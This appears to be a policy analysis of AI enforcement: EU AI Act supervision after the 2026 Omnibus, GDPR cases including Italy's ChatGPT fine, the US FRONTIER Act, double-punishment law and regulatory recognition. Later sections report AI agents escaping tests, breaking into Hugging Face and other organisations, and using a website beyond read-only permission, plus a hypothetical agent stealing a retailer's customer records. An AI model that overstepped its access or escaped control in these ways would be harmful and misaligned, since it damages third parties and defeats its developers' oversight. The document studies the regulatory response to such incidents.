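### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

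The original AI Act of 2024 let the AI Office supervise an AI system only when the same company provided both the system and the model it was built on. Even then, the Act did not clearly exclude national authorities. The EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new division of powers took effect on August 2.

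The Omnibus makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems and extends its authority to companies in the same corporate group. Without that extension, a developer could have chosen national supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. The Office also gained exclusive authority over AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. The Commission already supervises those platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

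Even where one company makes both the model and the system, the member states kept supervision of AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as power grids, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide themselves. The European Parliament and Council justify these exceptions mainly by pointing to the specialised supervision that already exists in some sectors.

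The exception for financial institutions is narrow. It applies to systems that a bank itself provides, and it matters only if the bank also built the underlying general-purpose model, because otherwise the AI Office would have no authority over the system. Few banks build such models. If a bank bought a credit-scoring system from the Californian developer, its financial supervisor would oversee how the bank used the system, and the AI Office would oversee how the developer built it. The two regulators would need to cooperate whenever it was unclear which company had caused a problem.

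The wording for police and border agencies is also a little careless. The clause refers to a paragraph of Article 74 that deals only with financial institutions, so read literally it might not exempt any police system, although the legislators almost certainly did not intend that.

The Omnibus also requires providers supervised by the AI Office to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the Office, which passes the reports on to the member state where the provider or its representative is based. If a high-risk system needs an outside test before sale, the Commission takes responsibility for the test and assigns it to a notified body.

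Information is hard to share even within the Commission. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images from its AI tool, Grok, appeared on the platform. If the Commission's AI Office obtained test results from X under the AI Act, the officials working on that case could use them only if X agreed. They could still request the same results under the Digital Services Act, so the restriction does little to protect the company and mostly creates duplicate paperwork.

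The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office can recover the costs of its work from companies that break the rules, but it can't use that money to hire people until it has won a case.

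### When national authorities disagree

Two authorities may reach different judgments about a system that member states still supervise. The Act has a safeguard procedure for such disagreements, which the Omnibus did not change. Suppose the Lyon start-up's chatbot poses as a human counsellor to people in distress, and Spain's authority considers it a risk to their health.

The Spanish authority evaluates the chatbot and, if it finds a breach, orders the start-up to correct the breach or withdraw the chatbot. The start-up gets at most 15 working days under the European Commission's *Article 79*. If the start-up does not comply, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the chatbot in Spain and notify the Commission and the other member states.

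The other authorities then have three months from receiving Spain's notification to object. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the Spanish measure counts as justified under the Act, and the other authorities must also restrict the chatbot in their own markets.

If France objects, the Commission consults Spain and the start-up and decides whether to uphold the Spanish measure. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives it until September 1, six months after Spain's notification. An objection on the last possible day would leave the Commission only three months. If it upholds the measure, every member state has to take similar action, and if it rejects the measure, Spain has to withdraw it. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as most emotion recognition at work, authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission must decide within 60.

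Under these rules, a Spanish ban can become EU-wide if no other authority objects in time. That default is sensible when every country has a working authority, but a country whose authority is short of staff or not yet set up will miss its chance to object.

The safeguard procedure also starts only after an authority has restricted a product. If Spain and France publish conflicting advice about the same rule, neither has taken a measure that the other can challenge. It does not deal with an authority that never acts, either. Spain could protect its own residents from a French product without waiting for France, but it could not force the French authority to investigate. For these reasons, the law firm CMS seems optimistic in hoping, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, that the procedure will solve most problems of inconsistency.

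Authorities can work together before they disagree by proposing joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in two or more member states, but they are not required to. The AI Office helps coordinate these investigations.

### How many authorities exist

Member states had to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, but most were late. By mid-September, only seven countries had a single point of contact on the Commission's public list, according to Euronews (2025). Marcelin reports that the number had reached eight in March 2026.

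A public list understates progress if the Commission is slow to update it. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reviewed the appointments themselves, and on June 17, 2026 it classed the position as clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Austria was classed as unclear because it had not yet appointed a market surveillance authority, so the user in Vienna would have had nobody in Austria to complain to. Denmark still had no national supervision on August 6, four days after enforcement began, B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The Commission can start infringement proceedings against late countries, and these cases may eventually go to court.

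The EU postponed most rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The Omnibus gave the late creation of national authorities as one reason for the postponement. Technical standards were also late, so the member states were not solely responsible.

The law firm CMS reports that member states have notified about 2,000 market surveillance authorities, an average of about 74 per country, which is surprising when so many countries are behind. CMS does not date the count, but it must be later than September 2025 because the firm cites an Italian law from that month.

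Most of the 2,000 authorities seem to be product inspectors that already existed. CMS describes regulators for 38 categories of product, and its examples include Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. Some of the categories, such as cosmetics, tobacco and textile labels, are not in the AI Act's own list of product laws. Many of the 2,000 may never handle an AI case, so the count is a poor guide to how many agencies a developer will deal with. It is also a poor guide to readiness, because a country can have dozens of lift and toy inspectors but nobody to check whether users are told they are talking to a chatbot.

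All 27 countries had named their fundamental-rights bodies by June 2026. CMS counts 208 bodies, ranging from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

Countries have also organised their regulators differently. Ireland had designated some 15 authorities by September 2025, in what it calls a distributed model, and was one of the few countries ready by then. A bank there can deal with a regulator that already knows its business, but a company that sells one AI product to banks, hospitals and broadcasters may have to deal with several. Germany's draft law, as CMS describes it, gives the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks, while other authorities keep their own sectors. Spain's draft makes a specialised AI agency responsible for most of the prohibitions and several types of high-risk system.

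Ireland's early start suggests that a country can start sooner by using its existing regulators than by building a new one. Ireland is only one example, though, and its quick appointments don't show whether 15 regulators will interpret the Act in the same way.

### The lead authority in privacy law

EU privacy law instead gives cross-border cases to a lead authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this is the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment. It investigates on behalf of all the countries affected and sends their authorities a draft decision. If they object and cannot reach agreement with the lead, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute with a binding decision. In December 2020, for example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and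 €50 million. Other authorities objected, the Board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million.

The AI Board has no comparable power. But the AI Act does not require Spain to wait for a lead authority in France before restricting a French product in Spain.

The GDPR allows some exceptions. Another authority can handle a matter that affects only its own country, take urgent temporary measures, or step in if the lead authority declines the case. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can bring its own case.

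### Italy's case against ChatGPT

OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded ten days later with the emergency order that made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about a month. OpenAI restored the service in late April after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

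The Garante then investigated for well over a year. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about it and had failed to report the breach properly.

By then Ireland's Data Protection Commission was OpenAI's lead authority. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, just before the emergency order, and the Irish regulator recognised it as the company's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. Other national authorities with open cases sent their files to Ireland. The Garante sent only the part of its file about continuing violations and kept the part about older ones, reasoning that it had jurisdiction when they took place.

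The Court of Rome rejected that theory. It suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a company that establishes itself in the EU during an investigation immediately gains a lead authority, which takes over every pending case in which no authority has made a final decision. The Garante issued its fine too late, nearly nine months after the company had established itself in the EU.

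OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court considered only this one. Almost exactly three years after the breach, nobody had decided whether the company broke the law when it trained ChatGPT. The case has moved to Ireland, where ADVANT Nctm expects the authority to take up the allegations.

After the ruling, the emergency order of 2023 looks better than the fine. The order came quickly, before any regulator was in charge, and OpenAI changed its service in response. The fine was prepared more carefully but achieved nothing. This probably reflects timing more than the merits of acting alone, and the Garante could have avoided the result by handing over the entire file in February 2024, as the other authorities did.

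The case also shows that a developer with no EU establishment may face separate investigations in many countries. By opening an establishment, it can move them all to a country of its choice, even when they are well advanced. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country as a "strategic lever" for managing risk. Under the AI Act, model developers can't choose a regulator this way for their models or their own chatbots, because the AI Office supervises them wherever the developer is based.

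### Central expertise and local knowledge

The case for central supervision is strongest for the largest models. Few people know how to test these models, and governments compete with developers to hire those who do. If the EU divided the AI Office's 36 evaluators equally among the member states, each would get little more than one. A chatbot's faults also often come from its underlying model, so it makes sense for one authority to examine both. And a developer with a single supervisor cannot exploit differences between national authorities, a problem that worries the researchers Marcelin cites on uneven enforcement.

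These arguments weaken as AI moves into particular industries. CMS argues that nobody can now regulate banking without regulating the AI that banks use, and the same is surely true of hospitals and power grids. An AI specialist in Brussels could measure how often a diagnostic program is wrong, but a medical regulator knows which of its errors would kill a patient and which a doctor would catch. Local authorities also speak the language of the people who complain, and can visit the offices and factories that use the system.

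Political pressure is another reason for caution about a single enforcer. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, so fining an American developer could hurt those negotiations. Some national governments depend heavily on American investment, but it is harder to pressure all 27 governments at once.

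The AI Office is the better choice to supervise developers' own chatbots, at least if it gets the staff. But its exclusive authority leaves a gap in emergencies. The Garante acted ten days after the ChatGPT breach. A national authority that now finds a dangerous chatbot of this kind may have to wait four months to learn whether the AI Office will look into it. The Office can move much faster, and privacy regulators keep their own emergency powers where personal data is involved. But many dangers don't involve personal data, such as a chatbot that gives lethal medical advice. The EU could let national authorities restrict such a chatbot until the AI Office decides, much as the GDPR lets privacy regulators issue urgent orders that last up to three months.

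## Several enforcers acting on the same conduct

One AI incident can break several laws, and the authority that enforces each law may open its own case. Suppose an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, escapes from a test that the hypothetical Californian developer is running, breaks into a Dutch retailer's servers and copies its customer records. The AI Office could ask whether the developer had controlled the model's risks, and a data protection authority could ask about the customers' data. Dutch police could investigate the break-in, and California's attorney general could ask why the developer took a month to report the incident.

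### How parallel cases go wrong

Most of the extra work concerns evidence. Every authority will want the agent's logs and interviews with the same few engineers, who are probably also trying to prevent a second escape. *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation*, by De Gregorio and Vicinanza, points out that the authorities lose time too. It distinguishes overlaps within one law from overlaps between laws, which are harder to resolve. For example, the AI Act's safeguard procedure can settle a dispute between Spain and France over the Act, but not one between the AI Office and a privacy regulator.

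Authorities can also give conflicting orders. A privacy regulator might tell the developer to delete the customer records while a prosecutor tells it to keep them as evidence. The developer could usually satisfy both by giving the prosecutor a sealed copy and deleting its own, but somebody has to notice the conflict and arrange this.

Fines may add up to more than any of the authorities would consider fair, because each authority may set its fine as if no other were imposing one.

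Sometimes no authority acts because each thinks another is responsible. Before the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, neither the national financial regulator nor the regional government of Lower Bavaria was policing the parent company for money laundering. Afterwards, each said the other had been responsible.

### Shared enforcement under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would prevent most duplicate lawsuits by giving the federal government priority. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, which would partly make up for the state laws that section 9 may displace. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government op-ed supporting the June draft, described this arrangement as "one clear national standard" backed by both levels of government.

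Under the U.S. House text, a state attorney general who opts in can receive the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the Under Secretary of Commerce, and can sue for the same remedies as the federal government: an injunction and up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Before suing over a transparency or reporting violation, the state attorney general must send the US attorney general and the Under Secretary written notice and a copy of the complaint, or send them on the day of filing if advance notice isn't feasible. The US attorney general can then join the case, argue any point in it and appeal.

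While a suit by the US attorney general is pending, no state can sue the same defendant over the same violations. If a state has sued first, a later federal suit pauses the state's case on the violations that overlap. The pause ends if the federal claims are dismissed "without a binding resolution on the merits".

This would spare the developer two trials over the same facts, but it would also let the federal government block a state suit it dislikes. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* criticized the June draft for letting federal lawyers freeze a state's case at any time by filing their own. The bill as introduced still allows this, and it does not require the US attorney general to show that the state's case is weak or to pursue the federal case quickly.

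States could still sue over anything the federal complaint leaves out. Because each day is a separate violation, a federal complaint about the first ten days of a forty-day delay might leave states free to sue over the other thirty.

The drafting has two gaps. The opt-in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so an administration hostile to state enforcement could decline to write them and argue that states had no way to opt in. The $10,000-a-day penalty for failing to register is in a separate subsection with no notice or stay rule, so the federal government and a state could both sue for it. That penalty is small for a frontier developer, and Congress could close this second gap with a cross-reference.

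### A weak federal settlement

Suppose the developer reports a critical safety incident 40 days after the bill's 72-hour deadline. The US attorney general sues in March and settles in June for $1 million and a promise to report faster. The maximum penalty is $40 million. California had opted in and thinks the settlement is far too lenient.

California's options depend on how the settlement ends the case and whether California had already sued. The bill does not specify whether a settlement is a "binding resolution on the merits".

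| How the federal case ends | If California had not sued | If California had sued first |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal that lets the federal government sue again | California can sue | The stay lifts |
| Dismissal that stops the federal government from suing again | The bar expires, but the developer can argue that the claim is spent | Unclear |
| Consent judgment, in which the court adopts the settlement as its own order | The same | Unclear, but California would probably lose |

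The uncertainty comes from two sentences that are hard to reconcile. The first stays the state's case "during the pendency" of the federal one, which suggests that the stay ends when the federal case does, whatever the outcome. That reading would make the next sentence, which lifts the stay after some dismissals, pointless, and courts try not to read statutes that way. The developer could also argue that California is trying to collect the same federal penalty a second time, even though the bill caps the penalty for each violation.

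A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a broad complaint and settle it cheaply by consent judgment. A judge would have to approve the terms, but judges usually defer to the government on them.

States have more independence in antitrust law. When the Justice Department settled its case against Microsoft in 2001, nine of the states that had sued alongside it rejected the deal and went to trial over the remedies. They won little beyond the federal terms, but they got to argue their case in court. Under the FRONTIER Act's rule, the federal suit would have put theirs on hold from the start.

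Congress could let opted-in states object to a settlement before the judge approves it. This seems better than specifying that a settlement never binds a state that did not sign it, because developers would then have much less reason to settle with the federal government, since dozens of states might sue the next day.

### Emergency orders

A lawsuit is too slow if a model is about to cause a disaster, so the bill lets one official, the Secretary of Commerce, suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, through, for example, a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending".

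The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary has to justify the order but can choose the hearing officer.

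A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must issue the final order while the provisional order is still in force, and a quick hearing leaves less time to do so. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week later.

Except for constitutional challenges, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review these orders, and only after the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court can review it on nonconstitutional grounds. For the example developer, 45 days without sales would cost about $740 million. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits the damage, but an earlier hearing before a judge would be fairer.

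The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan states this rule without explaining it. The rule is probably a response to the Trump administration's use of export controls on June 12, 2026, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, writing about the earlier draft, criticized the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process.

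Exclusivity would stop another agency from halting a model on this ground after the Secretary had declined to. It would still allow export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a rival country, and officials could easily present the same fear as one of those reasons.

The bill gives the Secretary little power to act unless there is an emergency. Fathom wants the government to be able to step in earlier and make companies close gaps in their safeguards. That seems right, because a developer could ignore an outside assessor's recommendations for months without creating an imminent risk of 50 deaths.

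### Double punishment in Europe

The US Constitution's ban on double jeopardy covers only criminal punishment, and even then a state and the federal government can each prosecute the same act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies more protection. Its ban on trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence covers regulatory fines severe enough to count as criminal in nature. On March 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice explained in two judgments when a second authority can still act.

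In the *bpost* case, Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over a discount scheme, but a court annulled the fine because the scheme did not break the postal rules. The competition authority had meanwhile fined bpost about €37.4 million over the same scheme. The Court of Justice held that two offences are the "same" if the facts are the same, even if the laws classify them differently. Authorities may then bring two sets of proceedings only if the laws pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules let the company foresee both cases. The authorities must also coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty must fit the seriousness of the conduct.

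In *Nordzucker*, two German sugar producers had discussed the Austrian market by telephone. Germany's competition authority punished the cartel, and Austria's then brought its own case. The Court ruled that Austria could proceed unless the German decision had already dealt with the cartel's effects in Austria. A second case would then be unlawful, because both authorities were enforcing the same competition rules for the same purpose.

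In the Dutch retailer example, the AI Office might fine the developer for failing to control the agent, and a privacy regulator might fine it for taking the customer records. If both are punishing the escape itself, the facts are probably the same. A late incident report to the AI Office and a late breach notice to the privacy regulator are more likely to count as separate facts, because they are two different failures by the developer.

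The two fines would probably pass most of the *bpost* test. The AI Act is meant to prevent large-scale harm and the GDPR to protect personal data, and the AI Act gives companies notice that the GDPR still applies. The fines are weakest on coordination, because neither law sets out a detailed procedure for the AI Office and a privacy regulator to run their cases together. De Gregorio and Vicinanza consider a forum for regulators, an EU law that would align procedures and settle conflicts, and a central enforcer for the largest cases. A forum would be quickest, and its minutes would help prove that the authorities had coordinated, but it could not stop one of them from acting independently.

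The maximum fines under the two laws total $420 million for this developer, or 7% of its revenue. The AI Act requires national authorities to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same act. Its separate rule on fines for model developers mentions only proportionality, so the AI Office would have to rely on *bpost* to deduct earlier fines. If the privacy regulator had already imposed $100 million and the whole incident warranted $150 million, the AI Office should impose no more than about $50 million.

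*Nordzucker* would matter if two countries, such as the Netherlands and France, applied the GDPR to a developer with no lead authority. If the Dutch regulator had already penalized the developer, the French regulator could punish only harm in France that the Dutch decision had not covered.

These limits apply only once the first decision is final, so both cases can run until then. They do not cover orders to repair or withdraw a model. EU courts have also long held that a fine imposed outside the EU does not prevent one inside it.

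### Responses to OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Outside researchers then reported that thousands of its agents had used a German website as a noticeboard between May and July, although they had permission only to read it. Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations. The European Commission responded in stages:

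- September 1: The Commission confirmed that it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).
- September 7: A spokesman said that the Commission had received OpenAI's report on the German website (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*). He did not say whether it arrived before the researchers published.
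- Also in September: The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* revealed.
- October: Commissioner Henna Virkkunen convened the AI Office's scientific panel on October 9. On the panel's advice, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluations and monitoring (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).
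- November 6: The Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).
- November 24: The Commission received the companies' answers, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.
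- December: The Commission planned to open formal cases that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

The Commission may not have jurisdiction over everything that happened. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources describe a different theory, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own internal research. This theory looks easier to defend, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage risks from development as well as from sale. The exemption would still be an obstacle if the model had never been on the market.

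The American response is harder to follow from Europe. Virkkunen said that several states were investigating. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus has no power to demand documents, but it plans to assess the causes of such incidents through contacts in industry and the intelligence community.

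Punto Informatico reports that Australian sites were also among the targets but mentions no Australian investigation. Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws instead of a dedicated AI act, so its authorities would have to treat an intrusion mainly as a computer crime or a privacy breach.

Coordination is documented inside the EU, where the scientific panel shaped the AI Office's questions. The evidence shows only that the EU and the other two countries acted at the same time. Virkkunen knew that American states were investigating, but neither ECO nor Bloomberg describes any exchange of evidence with them. An exchange might have helped, since she also complained that the Commission lacked an overall picture of the incidents, and the states may have been asking for the same logs.

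### The Grok investigations

Authorities moved faster in January 2026, after users of X had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them sexual:

- January 8: The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year.
- January 10–11: Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia did the same a day later.
- January 12: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act.
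- January 14: California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI, and two days later ordered it to stop producing the images.
- January 23: A group of 35 American attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter.
- January 26: The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act.
- February 3: Paris prosecutors searched X's offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. On the same day Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation of X and xAI.
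- February 17: Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X under the GDPR.

Regulators probably acted quickly in large part because the evidence was public. Anyone could see the images on X, whereas the records of OpenAI's agents were mostly in the company's own logs, and regulators had to wait for reports.

Several of these authorities worked together. The Commission said it had prepared its case with Ireland's media regulator, and the British privacy regulator said it was working with Ofcom. The two British cases complement each other, because Ofcom concluded that the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate images made in the separate Grok app, while privacy law covers xAI directly. The American attorneys general coordinated at least their letter. Indonesia and Malaysia acted on consecutive days, and the Commission opened its case twelve days after California opened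 its own, but this timing is not evidence of joint decisions.

X could face fines from both the Commission and the Irish privacy regulator over the same images. The Digital Services Act case concerns how X managed the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and the privacy inquiry concerns its use of people's data, so the two laws have different aims. Whichever authority finishes second would still have to show that the cases were coordinated and that the combined fines were proportionate.

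## One authority accepting another's findings

Several of the authorities that investigated OpenAI and Grok needed the same logs and images, and each had to ask for them. They could have saved work through recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test, audit or approval in place of its own. Aviation regulators have relied on recognition for decades and medical device regulators for about ten years, but AI regulators have hardly started to use it.

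### Four degrees of recognition

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, finds that the Californian developer's model can break into a company's network without human help. The EU's AI Office could rely on that work to four different degrees.

| Degree | What the AI Office would do | What the two bodies must share | What the AI Office gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
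| Using the evidence | Read AISI's logs and draw its own conclusions | The logs, and legal permission to pass them on | The choice of what the testers looked for |
| Accepting the test result | Take the measured success rate as correct, and decide for itself whether it is too high | An agreed method, access to the same model version, and confidence in AISI's competence | Routine repetition of the test |
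| Accepting the approval | Treat the model as safe enough because Britain does | All of the above, and a similar view of how much risk is acceptable | Its own judgment of the model |
| Accepting compliance with the other's law | Treat a developer that obeys British law as obeying EU law | Equivalent duties, and notice of any amendment | Some control over its own rules |

AISI tests models but doesn't approve them, so the last two rows are hypothetical.

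Governments already accept each other's test results on chemicals. A 1981 decision by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires members to accept safety data from a laboratory in another member country if it used agreed test methods and followed agreed rules of good practice. Government inspectors check whether laboratories follow those rules. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

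Accepting another authority's approval is riskier because it removes the second examiner, who might have caught a dangerous model that the first one missed.

### Deemed compliance in state AI laws

California's SB 53 allows the fourth degree of recognition for one duty, incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as compliant for as long as it does so. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates California law, so the state can still penalise it.

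The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to report incidents to California, so the state could stop receiving reports unless the federal government passes them on. Developers would still have to publish a safety framework under state law. Complying with the EU's AI Act would not replace reporting to the state, because the clause covers only federal rules.

Equivalence may be hard to judge even for something as simple as a deadline. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report most incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A federal rule with a single 72-hour deadline would be stricter than SB 53 for most incidents but looser for those with an imminent risk. The Office might therefore have to designate such a rule only for incidents without that risk.

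As of December 2026, California does not appear to have designated any federal rule. It has few candidates, since Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act and federal reviews of new models are voluntary. The clause would be most useful under the federal floor that Trahan now proposes, which would leave California's reporting duty in force alongside a federal one. If California designated the federal rule, a developer could satisfy both duties with one report.

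Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have treated a bank as complying with the whole act if its financial supervisor examined it under AI guidance that was at least as strict as the act and required regular checks for discrimination. The legislature replaced the act before it took effect.

Texas offers a weaker kind of recognition. Its AI law gives a company a defence if the company finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance is voluntary and NIST does not check who follows it, so a Texas court would have to decide whether the company had complied.

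### One audit for five medical regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began as a pilot in 2014, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use one audit of a device manufacturer. Before the program, a company selling heart monitors in all five countries could expect separate factory inspections for each. The audit covers the company's quality system, meaning how it designs, makes and tests its devices and handles complaints. The auditor checks this system against ISO 13485, an international standard, and the extra requirements of each participating country where the company sells.

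Private auditing organisations do the audits. The five regulators jointly decide which organisations to recognise after assessing their offices and watching them audit factories. They can also withdraw recognition. An audited company gets a full audit every three years and a shorter one in each year between.

The auditor grades each fault from 1 to 5 by a fixed formula. A fault that affects devices only indirectly, such as poor staff records, starts at 1, and one that affects them directly starts at 3. The auditor adds a point if a recent audit found the same fault, another if the company has no written procedure for the task, and another if defective devices left the factory. Suppose the heart monitor company fails to test its sensors, an auditor caught the same failure last year, and some faulty monitors reached hospitals. The fault starts at 3 and rises to 5.

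The auditor must alert the regulators within five working days of finding a grade 5 fault, at least three grade 4 faults, a threat to public health or signs of fraud. The grading formula leaves a lenient auditor little room to play down a fault once it is in the report, but it has no effect on faults the auditor leaves out.

The five regulators use the audit in different ways. Canada requires it for all but the lowest-risk devices and still decides whether to license each device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections, but sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem and separately decides which devices may go on sale. Brazil and Japan can use the audit report to skip or shorten an inspection, and Australia treats it as evidence when it assesses a manufacturer. None has agreed to accept another's approval of a device.

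The program works partly because it audits a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its products. AI regulators could probably start with procedures too. California, Illinois and the AI Office would all want to know whether a developer follows its own safety framework, protects its model from theft and reports incidents promptly. They could share one audit of those practices long before they agreed on whether a particular model was safe.

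### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely heavily on each other's approvals. Under an agreement between the United States and the EU, the regulator in the manufacturer's home territory certifies a new aircraft. The other regulator then validates that decision, concentrating on new or unusual features instead of repeating all the work. This saves both sides a great deal of engineering time, because airlines in both territories fly Boeings and Airbuses.

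The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. False readings led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

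EASA had relied on the FAA, and the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. During development Boeing let MCAS move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far as first planned, but some of the FAA's key specialists did not learn of this. A panel with members from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. EASA's approval therefore added little independent checking.

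EASA's trust in the FAA broke down within days of the second 737 MAX crash. EASA grounded the aircraft on March 12, 2019, while the FAA was still defending it, and the FAA grounded it a day later. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve every design change itself and carry out its own wider review. It also said it would not let the aircraft return to service until investigators understood the crashes and pilots had proper training.

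EASA examined the Boeing 737 MAX's whole flight control system, not just MCAS, and studied how pilots coped with many alarms at once. Its own test pilots flew the aircraft in September 2020. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA and under different conditions. For example, EASA let crews switch off the control column's shaking when it falsely warned of a stall, and temporarily barred them from flying certain high-precision approaches.

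EASA stopped deferring to the FAA on one aircraft, but it left its agreement with the United States in place and went on accepting much of the FAA's other work. It could do this only because it still had its own engineers and test pilots. If an AI regulator had always accepted someone else's evaluations and then stopped trusting them, it would have no staff to do its own.

### Joint tests by government AI institutes

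Government AI institutes have begun to build some of that shared competence. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the British technology department, DSIT, the network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

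The network has published three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search for later tests found none. All the published results therefore predate the current generation of models.

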